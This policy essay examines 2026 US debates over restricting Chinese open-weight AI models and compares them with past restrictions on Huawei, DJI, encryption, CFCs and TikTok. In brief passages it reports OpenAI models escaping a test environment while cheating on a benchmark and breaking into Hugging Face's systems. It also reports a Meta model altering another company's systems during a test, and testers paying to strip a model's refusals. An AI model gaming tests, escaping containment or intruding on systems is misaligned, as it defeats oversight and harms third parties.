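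Startups were the first to organise. On 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote on behalf of nearly 200 of them to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, the association asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which it warned would put hundreds of startups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

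These letters nearly match what the dependence argument predicts. In the 2024 fight over SB 1047, startups mostly feared losing models that did not yet exist. In 2026 they were defending access to models they could already download, and some had built products on them. The claim that hundreds of companies would die is unproven, and the people making it have a strong interest in being believed. A startup that could switch to an American open model would survive a ban on Chinese ones.

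The larger companies followed on 24 July with an open letter led by Nvidia and Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Dozens of companies signed on the first day, Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July to promote open models as tools for cyber defence.

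The letter doesn't mention China or any proposed ban. It concedes that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws more easily in an open model. It asks the government to provide computing power and shared training data and to avoid "premature restrictions". It also calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is the most permissive form of the "safe now, dangerous later" position, because it delays any restriction until somebody has already been harmed.

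One incident that month supported the point about defenders. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines. Hugging Face needed a capable model at short notice, so it did depend on open models here, although permission from a closed developer might also have solved the problem.

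On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies its framework for testing advanced models before release. An earlier executive order from Trump had allowed the government access to certain models up to 30 days before their release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models", 2026), the White House is asking developers to voluntarily submit closed American models that show state-of-the-art cyber abilities on benchmarks. American open-weight models are exempt, though the government might review them later if their capabilities jump.

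During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, which would exempt that version from the review. A company can therefore avoid the review's tests by publishing a model's weights, even though it cannot take them back.

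### Who signed

The letter as published on Microsoft's site has 273 names. Sorted by main business, they fall roughly as follows:

| Group | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use AI in their products, or sell software tools to those that do | 200 | DoorDash, Coinbase, Uber, Spotify, Siemens, Replit |
| Hosts and cloud companies | 25 | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI, Hugging Face |
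| Model developers | 20 | Meta, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere, Reflection |
| Investors, associations and non-profit groups | 20 | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation |
| Chip and server sellers | 8 | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell |

These groups overlap. Google could be counted as a host or a developer, and Nvidia publishes models as well as selling chips. The first group also includes many small companies that sell programming tools and would gain from a larger market no matter which models their customers chose.

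Even so, the contrast with 2024 is large. The registered opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024 were nearly all associations, and none was known for building products on open models. In 2026, most of the letter's signatories were companies that use or support open models. Olson expected large, scattered groups to stay quiet, but signing a letter takes almost no effort, so hundreds of signatures do not contradict him. Nvidia and Microsoft organised the letter, as his theory would suggest.

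A signature is also weak evidence of dependence. The letter gives no figures for what any signatory would lose, and a company could sign because it likes cheap models or wants to please Nvidia. DoorDash signed, but it told Congress that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately. Airbnb, which the House committees had been investigating since April, did not sign. Thomson Reuters, which had built a model on Qwen, did not sign either. Companies that rely on Chinese models may prefer not to advertise it, so the list probably leaves out some of the companies that restrictions would hurt most.

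Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

### Would closed-model companies gain from a ban?

In their letters, the startups said Anthropic and OpenAI stood to win the market if the government banned Chinese models. Sacks made a similar charge against Anthropic, which had refused to sign the industry letter. He and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

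Amodei, who supports testing open and closed models alike, replied for Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like his from competition but said that this had never been his goal. He agreed with the letter that open models widen access and give customers more control, but he objected to its claims that they necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders over attackers.

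OpenAI signed the letter and had published an open model of its own, but it was also warning officials about distillation and the risks of powerful open models. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI could sign because the letter is vague about which restrictions would be premature.

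Both sides have a financial motive. Nvidia gains from every model that runs on its chips, and companies that host models need models to offer. A ban might not help the closed companies much. Axios notes that restricting open models could raise the cost of AI and slow its adoption, which might hurt the leading laboratories as well.

The government's decisions also do not appear to favor closed-model companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably have to submit their best models for testing, while American competitors that publish weights do not. If Anthropic was trying to use safety rules against open developers, it had little success.

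### What the government did instead

The government continued to act against Chinese AI companies after August, mostly without restricting their American users. In an advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The advisory gave American companies a reason to be careful but did not require them to stop using any models.

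*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of 15 October, the Commerce Department had not added any Chinese open-model developers to the Entity List over distillation. Many people had expected it to do so. Meanwhile, Anthropic had tried to solve part of the problem itself by preventing users from editing the conversation history to extract a model's reasoning.

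The government did impose one restriction on use. On 19 October a Federal Register notice revealed that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. An agency can ask for an exception if, for example, removal would prevent it from doing essential work, and CISA decides whether to grant one.

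The department issued the order before publishing it. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates the letter containing the order to 26 June, while Bot Mutiny gives the original release date printed on the order as 24 July. On either date, the industry letter had not yet gathered most of its signatures. The department later published the order without an exemption for open models, and possibly with no change in scope.

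Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own online service, which sends users' data to servers in China. They do not apply to an agency that runs downloaded weights on its own machines, but the order also warns that the models themselves may contain malware. The order names only DeepSeek, although Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

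In November the administration turned to the supply of new models. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported on 16 November that new rules restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

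The chip rules, like a release restriction, could make American companies wait longer for the next version of Kimi, but they would not take a working model away from anyone.

On 18 November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. Three people familiar with the plan said it was meant to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan would become a formal rule. Even if it did, companies could keep using Chinese models such as Qwen if they disclosed it.

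### The House report

Two days later, the two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Its tone is much harsher than the administration's. The press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), announced that China was trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The report makes 12 recommendations, and two of them would restrict use:

- Federal systems and federal contract work could not use Chinese-developed models, apart from a narrow waiver process.
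- Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, could not use the models for high-risk functions.

These recommendations from two committee chairmen go further than the DeepSeek order because they would cover every Chinese developer and reach private companies. A software company with a federal contract might have to remove Qwen from its government work, and might find it simpler to remove Qwen from everything. But the recommendations are not a bill, and they would still let Airbnb use a Chinese model to summarise its customers' calls.

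Other recommendations would prepare for stricter rules without imposing them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for recording a model's origin, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The chairmen also want the government to support American open models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they asked Trump to give developers access to federal computing power and have agencies use the resulting models.

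The order of these proposals suggests that dependence influenced even the committees most hostile to Chinese AI. After finding that American open models could not yet compete, they made building a better alternative their first recommendation and did not propose a general ban. This is consistent with step 6 of the dependence argument, in which legislators settle for a narrow rule because a broad one would cost too much. However, legislators who simply wanted American developers to win the market would probably have made the same recommendations.

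### Did the campaign make the difference?

The campaign might have influenced the decisions not to restrict private companies' use of Chinese models and to exempt American open models from testing. The two decisions may have had different causes.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption came "in part from a successful campaign" by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to excuse them from safety reviews, so he thinks the campaign "overshot its mark". If he is right, companies trying to defend their access to Chinese models also weakened the testing of American ones. That would be a serious problem for people who hold the "safe now, dangerous later" position, because they rely on tests to show when a model has become dangerous.

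His account fits the dates, since the framework is dated 31 July, a week after the industry letter. But he offers no document or official's statement showing that the campaign changed the framework. Bot Mutiny notes that in a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, the government withheld all 30 records it found on the framework. If a draft from early July already exempted open models, the campaign cannot have caused the exemption.

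A simpler explanation is that the administration had favoured open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Sacks was defending them inside the White House. Officials who already believed open models helped America compete would not have needed 270 companies to persuade them, but the campaign may still have helped Sacks win the internal argument.

The evidence is better for the other decision. Between August and November, the administration avoided measures that would disrupt American companies but went ahead with those that mainly hurt Chinese developers or the government itself, as one would expect if fear of industry held it back. Reuters' sources also said directly that officials wanted to avoid angering industry, but the sources were talking about the disclosure plan in November and may not have been describing the July decisions.

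Three other explanations compete with the campaign:

Dislike of regulation only partly explains the White House's approach. An administration that opposes regulating AI would be expected to choose voluntary measures and leave all developers alone. The testing framework is voluntary, and Reuters' sources described the disclosure plan as part of a broader stance against regulation. But dislike of regulation does not explain why the White House treated open and closed models differently. MacCarthy also calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls. The administration had used such controls against Anthropic in June.

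The administration was evidently willing to annoy Beijing around Trump's meetings with Xi Jinping, which suggests that protecting their relationship was not its overriding concern. The distillation advisory came two weeks before Xi visited Washington on 24 September, although the DeepSeek order became public only after the visit. New chip rules came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and spoke warmly about China. The administration may still have thought a ban would go too far, since even the DeepSeek order led China's commerce ministry to promise "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Diplomacy does not explain the exemption for American open models, in which China has little stake.

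Officials may have avoided a ban because they doubted it would work. That would fit their choice of measures they could enforce, such as rules for their own agencies and limits on chips. The AI reporter Tony Peng argued that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, because anyone else could download the weights abroad. MacCarthy answers that most people need a repository or a cloud company to get or run a large model, and American law can reach those. He is probably right about most businesses, but less so about a determined group with its own hardware. Such doubts also don't explain the testing exemption, because the government can test an American model before release, when a single company has the only copy.

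These explanations could all be true. The Commerce Department had considered listing Chinese laboratories in 2025 but had not done so, which shows that the administration was reluctant before the campaign began. Most likely, the campaign strengthened this reluctance and made an outright ban less attractive, while the exemption resulted more from an existing administration policy.

Even if the campaign was decisive, users' dependence on open-weight models may not have been. Nvidia would want to sell chips and Microsoft would want to host models even if every customer could switch models in an afternoon. Showing that dependence mattered would require evidence that the burden on users influenced officials, such as an estimate of how many products a ban would break. No such estimate has come out of the administration. DoorDash's figures on replacement times appeared in the November report, months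 after the main decisions.

### A dispute about China more than danger

The 2026 proposals singled out models by where their developers were based. Officials complained that Chinese companies had copied American models, might expose data to Beijing and were making American companies dependent on them. Because these complaints did not depend on a model's capabilities, they would have applied to even a very limited Chinese model but not to a very dangerous American one.

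This makes the episode an imperfect test of the "safe now, dangerous later" position, whose supporters want rules that depend on what a model can do. Opponents of a ban on Chinese models could truthfully say that it would take harmless models away from legitimate businesses while leaving attackers with their copies. That argument would be harder to make against a rule that stopped the release of one model after it had failed a test for biological weapons.

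In other respects, a ban on Chinese models should have been easier to pass than a ban on all open models. American developers would have gained customers, users could have moved to American open models, and hostility to China is common in both parties. The ban failed partly because users lacked good American substitutes. That may change, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean that a ban on all open models would have no chance.

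Evidence about the danger of open-weight models arrived in September. An American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests AI models for the government, identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

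Several South Korean banks and other financial institutions were hacked within days of each other in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committee treats this as an early warning, but it does not establish that a closed model would have prevented the attack or that the attacker needed AI to succeed.

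By late November the government had not announced a rule against models with these abilities. Zhipu's weights were already public, so a release restriction could not have recalled them. But the government could have extended its tests to American open models or asked hosts to stop serving the most dangerous ones. The White House had kept the option of reviewing open models after a jump in capabilities. There is no public sign that it treated Zhipu's model as a reason to do so, perhaps because the framework covers only American developers.

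One of the government's own agencies had identified a large rise in capability, yet the policy debate remained mostly about China. This is more troubling for the "safe now, dangerous later" position than the failure of the ban. Dependence need not have been the cause, because the government had no existing law or framework for deciding how to respond to such a finding.

### The June order against a closed model

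The same government had moved much faster against a closed model. In June 2026, weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, it issued the order described above, which led Anthropic to disable Fable and Mythos for everyone.

People and companies also depended on Fable, and for a time they lost all access to it. The order is therefore evidence against the idea that a government will never take a working model away from its users, and against the view that this administration held back in July simply because it dislikes intervening in AI.

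The closed model was easier to restrict because the government had to instruct only one company, which could switch the models off at once. Anthropic could also change Fable and put it back into service, so users would lose access for only weeks or months if an order proved mistaken or excessive. Officials can more easily act on uncertain evidence when they can undo the decision.

An order against Kimi K3 would have had to apply to every American company that hosted or ran it, and it would not have affected copies elsewhere. Moonshot could have published a safer version, but it could not have added safeguards to the copies people already had. The government therefore could not have made repairing those copies a condition of lifting the ban.

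## When have governments restricted a technology that people already depended on?

The House committees' report compares Chinese open models with Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which Americans had bought in large numbers before the US government restricted them. Governments have also restricted strong encryption, ozone-damaging chemicals and TikTok. The five cases differ in how much people relied on the technology, when the warning came, what the government restricted, what the restriction cost and how it turned out.

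### Huawei and ZTE network equipment

Small and rural American phone companies bought equipment from two Chinese manufacturers, Huawei and ZTE, because it was cheap and worked well. The largest American carriers mostly bought from other suppliers. The smaller companies came to depend heavily on the equipment because the radios on a carrier's towers have to work with the computers that route its calls, so changing supplier can mean rebuilding much of the network while customers are using it.

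In October 2012, the House Intelligence Committee's *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2012) warned that consumers increasingly depended on a small group of equipment suppliers. The committee wanted regulators to block Huawei and ZTE from merging with American companies, and it wanted the government to keep their equipment out of its own systems (Pennington, 2012, *US panel*). It did not propose making private carriers remove the equipment, and small carriers continued to buy it.

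More than seven years later, Congress passed a law, signed in March 2020, that stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on the equipment and created a fund to pay smaller carriers for removing, replacing and destroying what they had. The law was close to what this report calls a use restriction, because it applied to equipment already running.

In 2020, carriers estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion, and Congress appropriated $1.9 billion. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications, later approved $4.98 billion in costs, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The fund could pay only about 38 percent of the approved costs until March 2025, when the FCC borrowed the other $3.08 billion from the Treasury. It repaid the loan in September 2026 from a spectrum auction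 that had raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

The removal sped up once the money arrived. Carriers had finished 13 of 126 projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the others missed the May 2026 deadline and got extensions. About 35 percent of the carriers that filed updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment, and smaller shares blamed labour shortages, bad weather or slow permits. The removal is succeeding, but less than half of the projects were finished almost 14 years after the warning.

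### DJI drones

Police, firefighters and farmers adopted drones from the Chinese company DJI for similar reasons. Police1's *Leading beyond the DJI drone debate* cites one estimate that American public safety fleets have roughly 25,000 of them. *Many Americans have come to rely on Chinese-made drones* (Tang, 2024) describes a North Carolina farmer who spreads fertiliser with a $35,000 drone instead of a $250,000 ground sprayer. A Tennessee fire captain who could no longer buy DJI products was quoted $5,000 to replace a drone that would have cost at most $1,500.

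These users depended on DJI's prices and performance more than on the company itself. DRONERESPONDERS (2019), a group for public safety drone operators, called its members' loyalty to DJI "tenuous". Members would probably have switched to an American drone that was as good and as cheap.

Federal agencies acted early on the security concerns by restricting their own drones. In January 2020 the Interior Department, which manages federal lands, stopped buying drones from companies based in adversary nations and banned their use except in emergencies. The bureaus studied in GAO's *Federal Lands* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, then halted all non-emergency drone flights until October 2022. The department lost chances to collect data on wildlife, land and infrastructure. In less than three years it let staff fly its existing drones again, but it kept the ban on most purchases.

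Florida went further and banned its public agencies from flying Chinese drones. Officers complained that the approved models cost more and performed worse, and legislators then provided $25 million for replacements. More than 90 percent of the state's law enforcement agencies had used DJI drones in 2022, and Tang reports that the share fell to about 14 percent after the ban. These figures come from a non-profit that also trained agencies for the switch. Its director called the process "an absolute mess", because agencies had to change their software, accessories and network settings and retrain their pilots. Autonomy Global's *Beyond the Headlines* argues that a gradual phase-out would have caused less disruption.

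The sheriff's office in Orange County, Florida, spent nearly $580,000 replacing 18 drones, or about $32,000 each, and the state reimbursed nearly $400,000. The office later said that the transition had gone well and that its new fleet was better. Among these cases, Florida's is the best evidence that a government can take a working product away from committed users within a year or two, if it pays much of the replacement cost.

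The national restriction of December 2025 was milder. The FCC put all foreign-made drones and their main components on a list of equipment that cannot receive the authorisation most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them. The listing affects only new models (FCC, 2026), so it worked like a release restriction. Shops could still sell models that already had approval, and owners could still fly them.

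The agency soon began granting exemptions. In January 2026 it exempted drones that the Pentagon had cleared and those with enough American content, both until January 2027. In June it exempted toy drones, after the Pentagon found that they posed no security risk (Shepardson (2026), in *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*).

But in July the agency proposed to narrow the grandfathering by stopping imports and sales of some models it had already approved. One proposal, the FCC's *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026), covers nine companies, most of them suspected of selling copies of listed equipment under other names. Another covers foreign drones the FCC calls "military-grade", including many with thermal cameras or laser sensors. DJI called that plan a "total reversal", according to The Next Web's *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it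 already approved* (2026). Neither proposal would stop people flying drones they already own. As of 1 December, the "military-grade" rules were still at the proposal stage, according to Timm's *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (2026).

Nobody yet knows how the U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones will turn out. *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch* (Diaz, 2026) reports that police forces face higher costs. The American alternatives have weaknesses too. When Beijing sanctioned Skydio, the leading American drone maker, in 2024, the company had to ration batteries because it bought them from China.

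### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. For decades American law classed most encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a licence to export any with long keys. Few businesses outside banking used encryption in 1990, so the rule cost the economy little. Then people began to shop and bank online, which is unsafe without encryption, and by the late 1990s browsers, shops and banks relied on it.

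The warnings about strong encryption and the restrictions on it both came before people depended on it. Intelligence agencies had long worried that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their messages. The controls applied only to exports, so the software company Netscape made a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for most customers abroad.

The export controls left foreign users with weak security, and American companies feared losing sales to foreign rivals. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in about eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. Both demonstrations made the harm from the controls easier to see, while the intelligence that the controls protected stayed secret.

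Encryption software also got past the controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on source code violated freedom of speech, though the court later agreed to rehear the case.

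In January 2000 the Clinton administration largely gave up restricting encryption exports. It let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after one technical review, and let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

Encryption is the closest of the five cases to open-weight models, because both are digital files that anyone can copy. The government restricted encryption before almost anyone relied on it, but growing dependence still helped weaken the restriction, so acting early may not be enough. Software companies might have won even without online commerce, since strong encryption was available abroad and the courts were turning against the government.

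### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded foam and cleaned circuit boards. People depended on them far more than they now depend on open models. Refrigerator owners could not simply switch coolants, because manufacturers had designed the machines around CFCs.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when other propellants were easy to find, but still allowed CFCs in refrigeration. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

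The Montreal Protocol restricted the production and trade of CFCs but not the use of existing machines, so owners could keep their refrigerators and refill them with recycled CFCs. At first it required rich countries to halve their consumption by the late 1990s. As substitutes appeared, governments tightened the schedule to a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones, with exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

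Substitutes for most uses of CFCs arrived partly because of the restriction. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. It resumed the research in 1986, when rules looked likely and it could hope to sell the replacements. Some electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning, so the change cost them less than they had feared.

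Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer countries switch. The treaty also barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries another reason to join. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

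Some producers violated the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. Enforcement worked because the chemical shows up in air samples wherever someone releases it.

### TikTok

TikTok said in 2024 that 170 million Americans used its app. Most could have watched similar videos on Instagram or YouTube, but people who earned a living on TikTok could not move their followers to another app. U.S. officials had worried since at least 2019 that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, might give Beijing data on Americans or change what they saw. President Trump tried to ban the app in 2020, but courts blocked him.

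In April 2024, Congress passed a law by large majorities in both chambers that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies would face penalties of up to $5,000 for each user they served. The law therefore regulated the companies that distributed and hosted the app, and with 170 million users, the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion. It did not compensate anyone who earned money on TikTok.

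The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, and TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of 18 January. Service resumed the next day, after Trump promised to suspend enforcement. He had gained a large following on the app and campaigned on saving it. He ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then renewed the order repeatedly until January 2026, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost a month, until the government assured them they would not be punished.

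In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American app. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit, and licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture. Critics doubt that this arrangement meets the law's requirement to end cooperation over the algorithm. The government changed TikTok's ownership, as Congress had wanted, but was not willing to take the app away from its users.

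In this case, legislators passed a strict restriction, and the president declined to enforce it. Based on the political argument about dependence, one would have expected legislators to reject the restriction or fill it with exemptions.

### What separated success from failure

The table compares the five cases on conditions that might explain the results.

| Case | Substitutes | Suppliers | Compensation | Phase-in | Visible harm | Result so far |
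|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE | Good, but dearer | Two | About $5 billion | One-year deadlines, with extensions | None shown publicly | Removal under way |
| DJI | Dearer and often worse | One dominant | $25 million in Florida | Owned drones exempt | None shown publicly | New models barred, with exemptions |
| Encryption | Weaker keys only | Many, including abroad | None | None; the controls came first | Mostly from the restriction itself | Controls mostly lifted |
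| CFCs | Arrived during the phase-out | A few chemical companies | Over $4 billion for poorer countries | About nine years or more | The ozone hole | Almost complete |
| TikTok | Similar apps, without the followers | One | None | 270 days, then repeated delays | None shown publicly | New owners, same app |

These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they are famous disputes chosen for their apparent relevance. Three of the five are American actions against Chinese companies. The selection leaves out technologies that governments restricted with little dispute and restrictions that nobody dared to propose. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of conditions that occurred together. The Montreal Protocol, for example, had every advantage in the table, so its success can't show which mattered most.

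These cases support some weaker conclusions. The depth of dependence does not explain the results, because people needed refrigeration more than they needed TikTok. Visible harm helped with CFCs but was not necessary, since Congress paid to remove Huawei's equipment without public proof that China had used it for spying. Compensation has the clearest effect, because work sped up in Florida and in the rural phone networks after the money arrived. Governments also found it easier to stop new supply than to end existing use. The Montreal Protocol did not require anyone to give up a refrigerator, and the Interior Department reversed its ban on flying Chinese drones but kept its ban on buying them.

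### Which of these conditions open models meet

Companies have only partial substitutes for open models, but DuPont's example suggests that a credible restriction can lead suppliers to develop better ones, so the lack of a full substitute is not a decisive objection. For models that could help someone make a biological weapon, a substitute might be an equally capable model trained without the dangerous material. A substitute would be harder to develop for models that could help with cyberattacks, because attackers and the people trying to fix security holes use the same skill to find them.

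Before release, open models meet the condition of having few suppliers, because only a small number of companies can train a leading model, just as only a few could make CFCs on a large scale. After release, an open model is more like PGP, because anyone with a copy can supply it to others. The companies suspected of selling disguised DJI products still needed factories and had to register each device with the FCC, but someone can rename a model and upload it again without a factory or registration. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly warns that altered models are far harder to trace than a radio on a tower.

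Switching models often requires no new hardware, and a software company does not have to climb towers, wait for good weather or apply for permits, so a business-use rule is much easier to obey. According to Smalley, the House report warns that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. That forecast is closer to the Huawei case than to DoorDash's estimate that it would need six months at most.

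The same ease of copying makes a rule much harder to enforce. The government can inspect a phone company's towers, and in May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that had refused to let inspectors in. An inspector could check which model a company's product was using, but could not prove that nobody had kept a copy of the old one on a disk at home. Air samples exposed the illegal CFCs, but there is no equivalent test for models that people run privately.

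Phasing in a restriction would give businesses the time they need to retrain and test a replacement, but it would also give everyone else time to download the restricted model. The FCC faced a similar problem in June 2026, when it ended sales of some older equipment, including products it had approved years earlier. It gave only short notice because importers might otherwise have rushed more of the equipment into the country. Importers have to buy and ship their stock, whereas anyone with enough disk space can download a model's weights for almost nothing. A government can avoid this problem by restricting a model's release before the weights are public.

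Grandfathering would also last longer for model weights than it does for machines. Drones crash and their batteries wear out, so a ban on new purchases gradually shrinks a fleet. The Interior Department has had trouble replacing its ageing drones because of such a ban. Most companies will abandon an old model when a better one appears, but because weights do not wear out, a model that can help someone make a virus will still be able to do so in ten years.

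A government could compensate companies that lose an open model, but it would have to work out what they had lost. The phone companies could submit invoices for equipment and labour. Open models are usually free, so most of a company's loss would come from rebuilding its product and paying more to run the replacement. Nobody keeps a register of users, and companies might exaggerate their reliance on a model to claim more money. Payments for retraining and testing fine-tuned products would be easier to audit than payments for lost savings.

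Open models do not yet meet the condition of visible harm, though the attacks on South Korean banks come closest. In this respect, open models are more like encryption in the 1990s than CFCs after the discovery of the ozone hole.

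## Does waiting until models are dangerous defeat itself?

Governments have sometimes restricted technologies that people already relied on, so dependence does not rule out a later restriction on open models. It may still count against the "safe now, dangerous later" position. People who raise it as an objection could be making any of three claims:

- Waiting is incoherent. Nobody can consistently support open release now and restriction later, because the release prevents the restriction.
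- Waiting fails without preparation. A later restriction will not happen unless somebody does something now to secure it.
- Waiting has a cost. Open release makes a later restriction less likely, and people who recommend waiting should count that loss against the benefits of openness.

A person can consistently favour different rules for different models, just as they can favour selling aspirin freely and morphine only on prescription, so the claim that waiting is incoherent is the easiest to reject. A person would contradict themselves only if they believed that releasing today's models makes restricting later ones impossible, yet supported release only on condition that a restriction could follow. Zuckerberg, Amodei and Buytaert have not said that they hold both views. They may be too optimistic about a later restriction, but their position would still be consistent if their forecast were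 wrong.

### Why a government might abandon its own plan

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan in advance but the planner will later have good reason to drop it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with expensive dams. The government would like people to believe that it will never build the dams, but they know that it will, so they build the houses and the government then builds the dams. It makes the best available decision at each stage and still ends up with the result it wanted to avoid.

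In the two-period version of their model, people first make a decision, x₁, and the government later chooses a policy, π₂. The best overall plan accounts for the effect of people's expectations about π₂ on x₁. By the time the government chooses π₂, x₁ has already been decided, so the government ignores that effect. The two approaches give the same policy only if expectations do not affect x₁, or if x₁ does not affect the outcome.

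Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is "not due to myopia". Even a government that cared about the whole future would build the dams, whereas the politicians Pierson describes neglect the distant future because voters judge them on the recent past.

Companies that build products on open models are like the people who build houses. A company that expects the government to back down from a restriction has no reason to keep a closed alternative ready. If most companies expect this, a restriction will be very disruptive, and the government probably will back down. If they expected the restriction to go ahead, they would prepare, and it would cost them less.

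The comparison is imperfect because a house cannot move off a flood plain, whereas DoorDash told Congress that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately. In the flood example, building the dams is also the right decision once the houses are there. A later government might likewise be right not to restrict open models, if users would lose more than everyone else would gain.

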